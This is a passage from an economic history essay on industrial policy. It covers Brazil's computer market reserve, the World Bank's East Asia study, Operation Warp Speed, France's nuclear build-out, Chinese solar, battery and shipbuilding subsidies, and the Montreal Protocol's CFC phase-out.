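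Large companies and public bodies paid most of this cost because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals bought smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65% of the market in 1991. Smuggling also undermined the policy's aim. According to Seward, firms that invested in research often lost out to competitors that copied foreign designs or used smuggled parts. Firms that obeyed the rules paid two to five times the world price for basic components such as transistors and picture tubes.

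Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised to end the protection by the end of 1992. Buyers put off purchases, and manufacturers cut prices and dropped their worst products. Quality-adjusted prices had been falling by less than 5% a quarter in dollars, and then fell by about 15% a quarter. In Brazilian currency, the change in the quarterly decline was smaller, from 6.6% to 9.4%. A 1991 law replaced the import barrier with tax relief for firms that did some manufacturing in Brazil and spent 5% of their revenue from these products on research.

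Tigre and Botelho (1999) report in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* that prices halved again between 1992 and 1996, and that by 1997 Brazilians were buying more than 1.2 million microcomputers a year. Most Brazilian hardware makers closed, moved into services or sold to foreign firms. The survivors included Itautec and Procomp, which made equipment for banks. Tigre and Botelho count them as a benefit of the old policy, along with a skilled workforce that attracted foreign investors. That is reasonable, but high inflation gave Brazilian banks their own reason to automate early, because they needed to process payments fast.

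Brazil's computer policy failed at its main aim. Without it, the country would have had far more computers sooner, though probably fewer people who knew how to design them. The government took more than a decade to reverse course, and did so only after a change of president. The tax relief has lasted much longer, though Brazil had to rewrite it in 2019 after the World Trade Organization ruled that it discriminated against imports.

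### How economists changed their minds

The American economist Anne Krueger explained in 1974 why such schemes might cost more than they appear to. If an import licence is worth $1 million, firms will spend up to $1 million to get it, on lobbying or on idle factories that help them qualify. She estimated that such licences were worth about 7% of national income in India and 15% in Turkey. In 1982 she and Baran Tuncer found that productivity had not grown faster in Turkey's more protected industries than in the others. By then many economists regarded industrial policy as a mistake, although East Asia did not fit that view.

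Japan's government thought the World Bank was ignoring that exception and paid for a study, which the Bank published in 1993 as *The East Asian Miracle*. Birdsall, one of its eight authors, was also the Bank's acting chief economist when the Bank reviewed it. She recalls that the vice president for East Asia objected to the word "strategic" in the subtitle, presumably because it suggested a heavy role for the state. At the time, the Bank was trying to talk Indonesia out of building a commercial aircraft industry.

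The report credited East Asia's growth mainly to stable prices and budgets, high saving, good schools and widely shared gains. It also found that general support for exports had worked, because exporters learned from foreign buyers and suppliers. But it judged that promoting particular industries, as Japan and South Korea had done, had generally not raised productivity across the economy. It warned that few developing countries had the officials needed to copy even the export policy.

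Critics attacked the way the World Bank's report, *The East Asian Miracle*, defined success. The report looked for industries whose productivity had grown unusually fast, and in South Korea these included textiles, which the heavy industry drive had not targeted. Dani Rodrik replied that the report described large government interventions at length and then credited the market. Robert Wade, an expert on Taiwan, wanted to judge each policy by whether it built up the industry it targeted. Alice Amsden complained that the Bank had not seriously studied how other countries might adapt the East Asian model. The report's own statistics left room for these objections, since differences in investment and other measured factors predicted only about 17% of the gap in growth between East Asia and Latin America.

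In 2003 Marcus Noland and Howard Pack reviewed industrial policy in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and concluded that selective policies had contributed little to growth. They relied heavily on correlations like those Beason and Weinstein found for Japan, which are weak evidence of what the policies caused.

Juhász and colleagues survey newer studies, many of them based on historical accidents such as the Napoleonic blockade, and claim that these are more favourable to industrial policy than older work. Governments usually managed to move investment and workers where they wanted, and the effects often lasted for decades. For example, French regions that the blockade sheltered from British cotton built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept it after the blockade ended.

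They do not claim that governments generally choose the right industries, or that whole countries gain. They write that most of these historical experiments are "too abstract to inform policy making in any realistic way". They make an exception for South Korea's drive, but think it was probably unusually effective. Bruce Blonigen's study of steel policies in many countries found that in developing countries, support for steel hurt the exports of industries that used steel, the opposite of the Korean result. Juhász and Lane wrote several of the studies they review, so they are not neutral judges of them.

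One of those studies suggests that factories that perform poorly can still help their industry. Many of the first French cotton mills had badly arranged factory floors and low productivity, but later mills learned from their mistakes and copied the layouts that worked. An evaluator who looked only at the first mills would have missed this benefit and called them a waste. Other firms had less to learn from Brazil's clone makers, because foreign firms had already solved most of the problems the clone makers faced.

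Governments have changed their methods. Tariffs make up less than 1.2% of the industrial policies that Juhász and colleagues counted worldwide for 2010 to 2022. Most of the rest are subsidies and help for exporters, and rich countries account for about three-quarters of the total. Birdsall still thinks the Bank's caution was roughly right, because measures of governance have barely improved on average. But she would now encourage better-governed middle-income countries to try policies that promote exports.

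### Testing the explanations

The World Bank itself explained the difference by state capacity, since East Asia had honest, well-paid officials whom politicians left alone. Evidence from South Korea supports this. Philipp Barteska and Jay Euijung Lee found that the success of its export promotion depended entirely on how able the officials were, mainly because able ones passed on better information about foreign markets. But Bangladesh became one of the world's largest clothing exporters despite a weak and corrupt administration. In 1979 the Korean company Daewoo trained about 130 workers from a Bangladeshi firm, and most of them soon left to start or join competitors. The government's main contribution was to let exporters import cloth without paying duty. A weak state may manage a policy that requires so little of its officials, whereas Brazil's computer agency had to police every machine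 and component that crossed the border.

The sociologist Peter Evans thought capable officials were not enough. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), he argued that they also need constant contact with firms, to learn what is going wrong, without becoming the firms' servants. Juhász and colleagues lay out the possibilities as a grid:

| | Close to firms | Distant from firms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of private interests | Developmental state | Rule-bound bureaucracy |
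| Not independent | State that serves its clients | Predatory state |

Evans compared South Korea with Brazil and India, and found that they differed less in their tariffs and subsidies than in how officials and firms worked together over time. Peru offers some evidence that other countries can learn to do this. In the 2010s its minister of production, Piero Ghezzi, held regular meetings with firms in industries such as forestry and fish farming. Each side kept a list of the obstacles it had to remove, and subsidies were generally not on offer. Some of these groups achieved little, but the forestry group's work led to policy changes. Japan is harder to explain, because MITI was both close to firms and fairly independent, yet much of its support went to slow-growing industries. The argument can also become circular, since it is tempting to describe a ministry as close but independent if its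 policy worked, and as captured if it failed.

South Korea tied support to exports, while Brazil let its computer makers rely on the home market, and the two cases together support the third explanation. French cotton is the counterexample, because the mills had no targets and France still went from a net importer of cotton textiles to a net exporter, although that national change is harder to attribute to the blockade. North American shipbuilders show why targets might still be useful. Behind trade barriers in the late nineteenth century, they switched from wood to metal, but there is little sign that they became competitive in world markets.

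Competition among supported firms also seems to help. A study of Chinese subsidies found larger productivity gains in more competitive industries. But Brazil's computer market had ten large producers and many small ones, and they competed mainly at copying the same American machines. South Korea's steelworks at Pohang, by contrast, succeeded without a domestic rival of similar size.

Copying a known model helped South Korea in steel and ships. Brazil's computer makers also copied, using designs that anybody could buy and take apart. The results differed partly because computer designs were changing faster. A steelworks based on a five-year-old design could still sell steel, but a computer five years behind was nearly worthless.

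No single explanation fits all the cases. The most useful common factor is whether someone outside the arrangement between government and industry could expose poor work. Korean exporters had to satisfy foreign customers, and French mills faced British cotton again once the blockade ended. Brazil's computer makers faced no such test until 1990, and then improved within months. This explanation rests on a handful of cases, but it also helps explain a success at the technological frontier, where there was nothing to copy.

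### Operation Warp Speed

The United States has long paid for frontier technology in emergencies. During the Second World War the government funded radar and mass-produced penicillin, and Juhász and colleagues report that places which received wartime research money were still producing more inventions decades later. Nearly all of this effect came from the 5% of places that had been the most inventive before the war. The defence research agency DARPA, founded after the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, works on a smaller scale. It hires scientists and engineers on three-year terms to choose projects and revise them along the way, and they add or drop milestones in nearly half of the projects. In 2013 DARPA gave early money to Moderna, then a little-known company trying to make vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a protein.

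On 15 May 2020 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort by the health and defence departments. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Developing a vaccine often takes about ten years, and the record was four, for mumps. The programme relied on three methods:

1. Officials backed six main candidates, two for each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used harmless viruses as carriers, and Novavax and Sanofi used proteins.
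2. They paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. A company would normally wait for the results, because if the vaccine fails it has to throw the doses away.
3. They promised to buy. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

Backing several candidates raises the chance that at least one works. If each had a 40% chance and their chances were independent, six would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But all six trained the immune system on the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Suppose there was a 20% chance that targeting the spike protein would fail for every candidate, and that otherwise each had a 50% chance. Each would still have a 40% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or 79%. That is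 still nearly twice the chance of a single candidate, and spreading the money across three technologies guarded against failures specific to one of them.

Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two vaccines never reached American patients. The government had committed about $18 billion.

It is harder to establish how much sooner the vaccines arrived because of the programme. Pfizer took no American public money for development and would probably have finished its trial at about the same time without the programme, though the advance order reduced its risk. Moderna depended on public money for both its trial and its factories. The programme therefore probably saved months rather than years, mostly by ensuring that there were two vaccines and many more doses in early 2021.

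Estimates of the lives saved by Covid-19 vaccines usually compare vaccination with no vaccination, which overstates the effect of any one programme. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, estimated that vaccines had prevented 3.2 million deaths in the United States by late 2022. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that they had prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in the first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues put the worldwide figure at about 2.5 million over more than four years, because they assumed that infections were much less deadly.

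Even the low figure would justify the cost. Spread evenly over two years, 3.2 million lives is about 130,000 a month. Dividing that by eight, roughly the gap between the two worldwide estimates, leaves about 17,000. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so making the vaccines available a month earlier would have been worth roughly $170 billion, about nine times what the programme cost. Most of those who died were old, so a lower value might be more appropriate, but the benefit would exceed the cost unless that value were below about $1 million.

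The programme had advantages that MITI's Fifth Generation project lacked. Work on related viruses had already given scientists a good idea of which protein to target, and a randomised trial with tens of thousands of volunteers would show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness. Such a trial is even harder to game than an export market. Officials also had other candidates, so they could stop buying one that disappointed.

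They did worse at vaccinating people, a job they had left largely to state and local health departments with little extra money. They had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million. The success also did not secure support for the technology, and in August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

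## State-led energy transitions in France and China, 1974 to 2026

Operation Warp Speed had vaccines ready within a year, but replacing a country's power stations or cars takes decades, which gives a government longer to make mistakes and suffer the consequences. France and China have both made such a change since the 1970s, in nearly opposite ways. France had one state company build a standard type of nuclear reactor. In China, cities and provinces subsidised hundreds of rival firms, which then undercut one another on price.

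### The Messmer plan

When oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. Britain and West Germany, by contrast, had plenty of coal. On 6 March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a crash programme of nuclear power. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity monopoly, ordered 16 reactors that year, doubling its order book.

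France had already spent twenty years developing its own graphite-gas reactor. Engineers struggled to make it profitable, and in 1969 the government dropped it for the American pressurised-water reactor (Mangeon and Roger, *A New Nuclear Plan for France?*). The French manufacturer Framatome built the new reactors under licence from Westinghouse. Messmer was therefore scaling up a technology that already worked, much as Japan had done with strip mills.

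EDF ordered reactors in long identical series so suppliers and building crews could repeat the same job. It also managed construction itself instead of hiring a contractor to do it. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, said its control of costs extended even to the steak in the site canteens. EDF financed about half the programme from its own income and borrowed most of the rest, much of it abroad with the state's backing.

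Parliament never voted on the plan. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) compares governments to the gods of Greek myth, large utilities to titans and the public to mortals. Engineers from the same elite state corps held the senior posts in the ministries, EDF and the atomic research agency, the CEA, and the public had no real say. When the mayor of Flamanville, in Normandy, wanted to ask residents whether they would accept a plant, the local prefect banned the word "referendum", according to *French Atomic Power Plan Produces Much Opposition*, a 1975 newspaper report. The vote went ahead as a "consultation". Mangeon and Roger describe demonstrations by tens of thousands of people, including one at Creys-Malville in 1977 where a protester died, so Grubler overstates the case when he writes of an "effective absence of any public opposition". Protest could change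 where EDF built, as when opponents stopped planned stations at Plogoff and Le Pellerin, but it never changed the programme itself.

### Fifty-eight reactors

EDF built 58 reactors in six series. Grubler gives the average time from the start of construction to the first connection to the grid, and his best estimate of the cost in thousands of 1998 francs per kilowatt:

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Built | Months | Cost |
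|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in the United States. Nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of French electricity in 1973, about 65% in 1985 and close to 80% by 2000.

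The planners had meant to build many more plants. Course slides from the ENS, an elite college in Paris, give the original targets as about 80 plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. France's 58 reactors produced some 400 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 6.9 TWh each, so 170 reactors would have produced nearly 1,200 TWh. The country used 430 TWh of electricity in 2000. In 1973 the official advisory commission had forecast that it would use 750 TWh, according to figures reproduced by Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power.

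Orders slowed abruptly after 1981, but EDF cancelled none of the reactors it had already ordered. Global Chance argues that the resulting surplus discouraged energy saving and renewables. EDF encouraged electric heating to use some of the surplus and sold the rest to neighbouring countries, and France became the world's largest net exporter of electricity. Exports reduced the cost of overbuilding, but EDF would have had fewer foreign customers if Germany or Italy had built as many reactors.

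### Did the reactors get more expensive?

In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler found that the real construction cost per kilowatt of French reactors rose by a factor of about 2.5, leaving out the final N4 series. Engineers had expected each reactor to cost less than the one before, and Grubler called the increase "negative learning by doing".

He had no accounts for individual reactors. He knew how much EDF spent on construction each year, when it started and finished each reactor, and roughly how spending on a reactor is spread over its construction. He then used a computer model to find the set of reactor costs that best matched the yearly totals. This method works reasonably well on average but poorly at the end of a programme, when any spending the model cannot assign elsewhere goes to the one or two remaining reactors. He estimated that Civaux 2, the last reactor,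 cost 20,200 francs per kilowatt, four times as much as the first series, with a range of 10,100 to 20,900.

In 2012 the state audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published construction costs from EDF's books. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, by Escobar Rangel and Leveque, used these figures and found that costs had risen less than Grubler thought. In 2010 prices, the auditors put the first plant, Fessenheim, at about €1.07 million per megawatt, the N4 plant at Chooz at €2.06 million and its successor at Civaux at €1.37 million. Grubler's model had estimated that Civaux was the most expensive plant of all.

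Escobar Rangel and Leveque agree that larger reactors cost more, but find that costs fell within a series of the same size and type as EDF gained experience. The audited figures are the better evidence, and they fit much of Grubler's explanation. He attributes the rise in costs mainly to design changes that had little to do with safety. EDF wanted bigger units, French manufacturers wanted to replace American components with their own, and the CEA wanted technological leadership. Each change meant that builders could no longer use some of what they had learned. These changes were probably a bigger problem for the programme than any failure to learn from experience.

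Even with the escalation, the electricity was cheap. Grubler puts its average cost, including construction, fuel and decommissioning, at about 0.2 francs per kilowatt-hour in 1998 prices, or roughly 3 US cents. This figure excludes Superphénix, an unsuccessful experimental reactor that cost about 65 billion francs over its life.

Some of this would have happened without the Messmer plan. EDF was already building pressurised-water reactors in 1971, and Belgium and Sweden also came to depend on nuclear power for around half their electricity. But few countries have changed how they generate electricity so completely, and a private company seems unlikely to have borrowed on that scale when demand was slowing. The plan achieved its main aim, freeing French electricity from imported oil, at a reasonable price.

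### The fleet since 2000

In 2007, EDF began building an EPR, a larger design that followed the N4, at Flamanville, expecting to spend €3.3 billion and finish in about five years. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024 and put the cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. Mangeon and Roger point to the long gap in reactor orders to explain the delay and overrun. Welders, engineers and managers had retired, and their successors had never built a reactor.

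Standardisation also meant that one design fault could affect many reactors. In December 2021 inspectors found corrosion near pipe welds at Civaux 1. Other reactors had the same pipe layout, so EDF had to shut and repair more than a dozen of them. Nuclear output fell to 282 TWh in 2022, from a ten-year average of 395, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*, and EDF lost a record €17.9 billion. The older series had a different layout and were largely unaffected, so the redesigns that had raised costs also introduced the fault.

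Meanwhile, politicians were changing direction. In 2014 the government set out to cut nuclear power to half of electricity by 2025. It later moved the date to 2035, then dropped the target in 2023. By then President Macron had announced six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2. This time Parliament voted on the plan, approving it by 402 to 130 in March 2023.

EDF's estimate for the six EPR2 reactors has since risen from about €52 billion to €72.8 billion, in 2020 prices. In August 2026 the government let EDF begin preparing a second site, at Gravelines (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). That October an official review found the programme on track (Deye, *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, 2026). A month later the Cour des Comptes warned that low electricity prices could make it hard for EDF to fund the reactors (World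 Nuclear News, *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns*, 2026). In December, with a final investment decision on the first six still pending, the president's Nuclear Policy Council called for eight more (World Nuclear News, *France launches second phase of EPR2 programme*, 2026). Macron justified the new reactors by forecasting that France would need up to 60% more electricity, although demand has barely grown since 2000.

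### German buyers and Chinese panels

The price of solar panels fell from more than $100 per watt in 1975 to about $5 by 2004, in 2024 dollars, before China had a significant solar industry. The market was still tiny because solar power cost far more than coal power.

A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed rate for twenty years. In 2004 a household with rooftop panels received about 57 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times what it paid for power. The rate for new installations fell every year, so panel makers had to keep cutting their costs to keep customers. German consumers paid for the scheme through a surcharge on their electricity bills.

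Many of the panels came from China. From 2007, Chinese city governments offered manufacturers cheap land, loans and tax breaks, partly because local officials who produced growth had a better chance of promotion. Suntech grew this way in Wuxi, as did LDK Solar in Xinyu. Chinese output rose by 76% a year from 2004 to 2013, and most of it was exported. After the financial crisis, European governments cut their support, and the European Union and the United States put tariffs on Chinese panels. The Chinese government then built up a home market. According to Columbia Business School, it introduced guaranteed prices influenced by Germany's, began reducing them in 2013 and ordered a phase-out for most projects from 2021.

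### What the city subsidies did

For *Ray of Hope?* (2025), Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues read every Chinese solar regulation they could find and identified 78 city subsidies. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one. Most paid for installing panels, 27 paid for making them, and 12 of those 27 also paid for research. Hefei, for example, covered 12% of the cost of a new production line.

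Cities with promising solar firms may have been more likely to subsidise them, which would bias a simple comparison. The study therefore used a version of difference-in-differences that constructs a weighted comparison group. Suppose patents had been rising by two a year in a subsidised city, while in two cities without subsidies they had been rising by zero and four a year. Weighting those two cities equally gives a comparison that also rose by two. The method weights the cities that never adopted a subsidy so that their combined trend runs parallel to the subsidised cities' trend before the policy. It cannot guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards without the subsidy.

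After a Chinese city introduced subsidies, its solar firms filed 64% more patents, or about 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. Revenue, exports and the number of firms also rose, and the patent gains lasted at least 13 years. Production subsidies had large effects, especially when cities also paid for research. Installation subsidies had no clear effect on local industry, which makes sense, since residents can buy panels made in other cities.

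Those gains could have come at the expense of other Chinese cities. To check, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the national economy in which firms take customers from one another but also learn from one another. They estimate that the city subsidies explain half of the fall in panel prices and 38% of the growth in revenue. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that counting avoided climate damage. Research subsidies gave the best value.

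"Half of the fall" could mean half of the drop in dollars or half of the proportional decline. Solar panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, so a panel that cost $100 in 2004 cost $9 in 2019. Without the subsidies, it would have cost about $55 on the first reading and about $30 on the second. Either way, Chinese policy made solar power much cheaper much sooner, but prices had been falling for decades and would have kept falling without it. In a 2026 summary of the study, the researchers attribute the rest of the fall to growing demand for energy in China and elsewhere. Foreign demand may matter more than that division suggests, because the early subsidies could hardly have worked without foreign customers.

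The study counts only benefits to Chinese citizens. Germany paid much of the early cost and then lost most of its own panel makers. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether Chinese competition slowed innovation in other countries or spread it.

### Electric cars and the battery list

China subsidised buyers of electric cars from 2010 to 2022. Between January 2016 and June 2019, a car qualified only if its battery came from a maker on a government list, and all the listed makers were Chinese. Chinese makers' share of the batteries in electric cars sold in China rose from below 70% to nearly 90%, then fell back after the rule ended. Sales at BYD and CATL, the two largest Chinese makers, grew much faster than those of their Japanese and South Korean rivals.

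The argument for such favouritism is learning by doing. Battery factories waste a great deal at first. Tesla and Panasonic's plant in Nevada initially scrapped 80 to 90% of its output and took years to get this down to 15%. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimate that a maker's costs fall by 9.2% each time its total past production doubles. If experience grows N times, cost changes by a factor of

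N^(−b), where 2^(−b) = 0.908, so b ≈ 0.14

A tenfold increase in a battery maker's experience cuts costs by about 27%. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers inferred them from car prices. Efficient firms also sell more in the first place, so the researchers isolated the effect of learning by using differences in subsidies between countries, which gave some makers extra orders for reasons unrelated to their skill.

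The more detailed results come from a January 2025 draft that estimated a learning rate of 7.5%. If makers had learned nothing, subsidies around the world would have raised electric car sales by 30% from 2013 to 2020. Subsidies and learning together raised sales by 170%, because each extra car made the next one cheaper.

The battery list moved production from Japanese and South Korean makers to Chinese ones that were then less efficient. It cost other countries about $5.9 billion, and Chinese drivers paid higher prices. China still came out ahead because its makers were on the steep part of the learning curve. By one estimate, the same rule in 2021–2024 would have left China worse off, so governments that copy it now may not benefit.

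Besides protecting the industry, the Chinese government let Tesla build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, which put pressure on domestic carmakers from 2020. In a review of the industry, Xing, Liu and Zhang attribute its rise to the combination of government support and intense competition.

### Shipyards and the cost to the whole economy

China also chose to promote shipbuilding. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said he hoped the country would become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015, and it did so years early. Its market share rose from 14% in 2003 to 53% in 2009.

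Chinese subsidies are mostly hidden, so *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) infers them from how shipyards behaved. After 2006 Chinese yards built more ships than their earlier costs would have justified, as if building a ship had become 13 to 20% cheaper. New yards also opened at a rate that expected profits could not explain. The paper treats these gaps as subsidies totaling $91 billion from 2006 to 2013. The total is uncertain because this method would also count any other cause of cheaper production as a subsidy.

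Each dollar of subsidy returned only 18 cents in lifetime profits to Chinese firms. About 70% of the extra output came at the expense of Japan and South Korea. More than two-thirds of the money helped new shipyards open, which drew in small, inefficient firms. *Industrial Policy* (2024), a shorter account, estimates that subsidies for production and investment would have returned 70 cents on the dollar in a slump, against 38 cents in a boom, when yards are stretched. After the 2008 crash the government stopped new entry and directed support to a list of approved yards. This improved the return, though officials favoured state-owned yards over more efficient private ones.

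The 18 cents is only loosely comparable to solar's $1.65, because it counts only profits, while the solar figure includes cheaper energy for consumers. Cheaper ships lowered freight rates by about 6% and may have raised China's trade by 5%, a benefit the researchers did not try to value. Still, they found no sign of learning by doing in the yards. Bulk carriers were a mature product, so there was little left to learn by building more of them.

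A government that backs many industries will have some successes and some failures. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates the combined cost of China's cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land at about 4% of GDP a year. It also estimates that the misallocation caused by these and other measures, such as trade barriers, lowers China's total factor productivity by 1.2%. The 4% is mostly a transfer from taxpayers and savers to firms, while the 1.2% is lost output. Because the second estimate measures only misallocation, it leaves out any gains from learning, like those in solar.

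### Overcapacity in 2026

Chinese provinces and cities tend to back the same industries. Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006–2010, and sixteen did so in the next round. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) analysed some 770,000 policy documents, 84% of them from governments below the national level. Firms in cities that copied others' choices ended up with lower revenue, profits and productivity, according to a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

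By 2024 Chinese factories could make roughly twice as many solar panels in a year as the world installed. Most of the largest makers lost money that year and the next. The carmaker BYD cut some prices by up to a third in May 2025, and its rivals followed. That summer China's leaders began a campaign against "involution", their term for competition that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. In April 2026 the government ended the value-added tax refunds that had made exported solar panels cheaper abroad.

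China has not lost market share, and it makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and about 70% of its electric cars. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes state support spreading to more layers of the economy and other countries depending more on Chinese suppliers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms, wrote the preface, but the direction of the trade figures is not in dispute.

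Overcapacity is partly a side effect of the method, and it has benefits. Firms that lose money cut costs, and buyers worldwide get cheap panels. Overcapacity becomes wasteful when unprofitable firms stay open. A mayor who has lent money to a factory and counts on its jobs has a strong reason to keep it open. Kornai described this problem in state-owned industry as the soft budget constraint.

### One design or many firms

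The French and Chinese methods suit different technologies. A reactor takes six years to build and costs billions, and a serious accident could contaminate a region, so it would be unwise to have forty cities each sponsor a design. France made its transition quickly because it had one capable buyer and a proven design, and the record suggests that EDF should have kept that design longer.

Panels and batteries are small, and factories make them by the million. A firm can try a new process on one production line and lose little if it fails. Learning also favours small products because it depends on how often output doubles. The longest French reactor series had 18 units, about four doublings from the first. The world's solar capacity grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019, more than seven doublings.

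Both governments overbuilt, for different reasons. France relied on a single set of forecasts, which proved wrong, and EDF had no competitor with a better one. In China, each city may have planned sensibly for itself, but together they built far too much. French engineers could see the whole programme and slow it down, as they did after 1981, while Beijing spent years trying to restrain local governments whose officials it had rewarded for growth.

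China is better placed than France was to keep its technical skills if work pauses. When EDF stopped ordering reactors, French skill in building them faded because no other company in the country was doing the work. A Chinese battery engineer whose employer goes bankrupt can take what he knows to a competitor.

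## Bans and limits on technologies

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, and India tested a nuclear device. Two years later, academics published the idea of public-key cryptography, which let strangers exchange coded messages that spies could not easily read. Governments or scientists tried to restrict all four technologies, with very different results.

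The second test is to estimate how far the technology would have spread if nobody had tried to stop it. This matters even more for a restriction than for a steelworks, because a restriction that works leaves little to see.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam because the chemicals neither burn nor poison people. CFCs are also stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this process in 1974. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica each spring.

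Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The first version was modest, but it let a two-thirds majority of members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty, and they soon did:

| Meeting | What rich countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve their use by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 |
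| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996 |

The treaty defines a country's use as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 used 80. It also weights each gas by the damage it does, so a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, counts as 0.8 tonnes of the refrigerant CFC-12. Each country could start with whichever uses were easiest to give up.

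Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty and selling CFCs to its members. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them either. Each new member therefore made staying out less attractive. For example, a factory outside the treaty that sold 20 tonnes at home and 80 abroad could sell only the 20 once all its foreign customers had joined. Members later banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide, with countries that had not accepted the controls on it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

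China and India would not join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer members the extra cost of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Poorer members also got until 2010 to end CFC use. In November 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

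The prospect of limits on CFCs helped to create the substitutes that accounts of the Montreal Protocol often credit for its success. Spray cans could use butane, but refrigerators had no good replacement in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had researched alternatives in the 1970s, cut back when regulation began to look unlikely, and resumed when it looked likely again. The substitutes also gave large producers a reason to accept a ban, since they could sell these more expensive chemicals only if nobody could undercut them with CFCs.

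Members of the Montreal Protocol have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

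The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling the pole. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues of a world without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The simulation assumes that CFC production would have kept growing, though some countries would surely have acted alone. Even so, it is hard to think of a policy with a larger effect on its target.

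Parties to the treaty have had to correct mistakes in it, and one remains. The first replacements for CFCs included HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 limits HFCs too, and world production of them peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that much more does. They project losses of 3.6%, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

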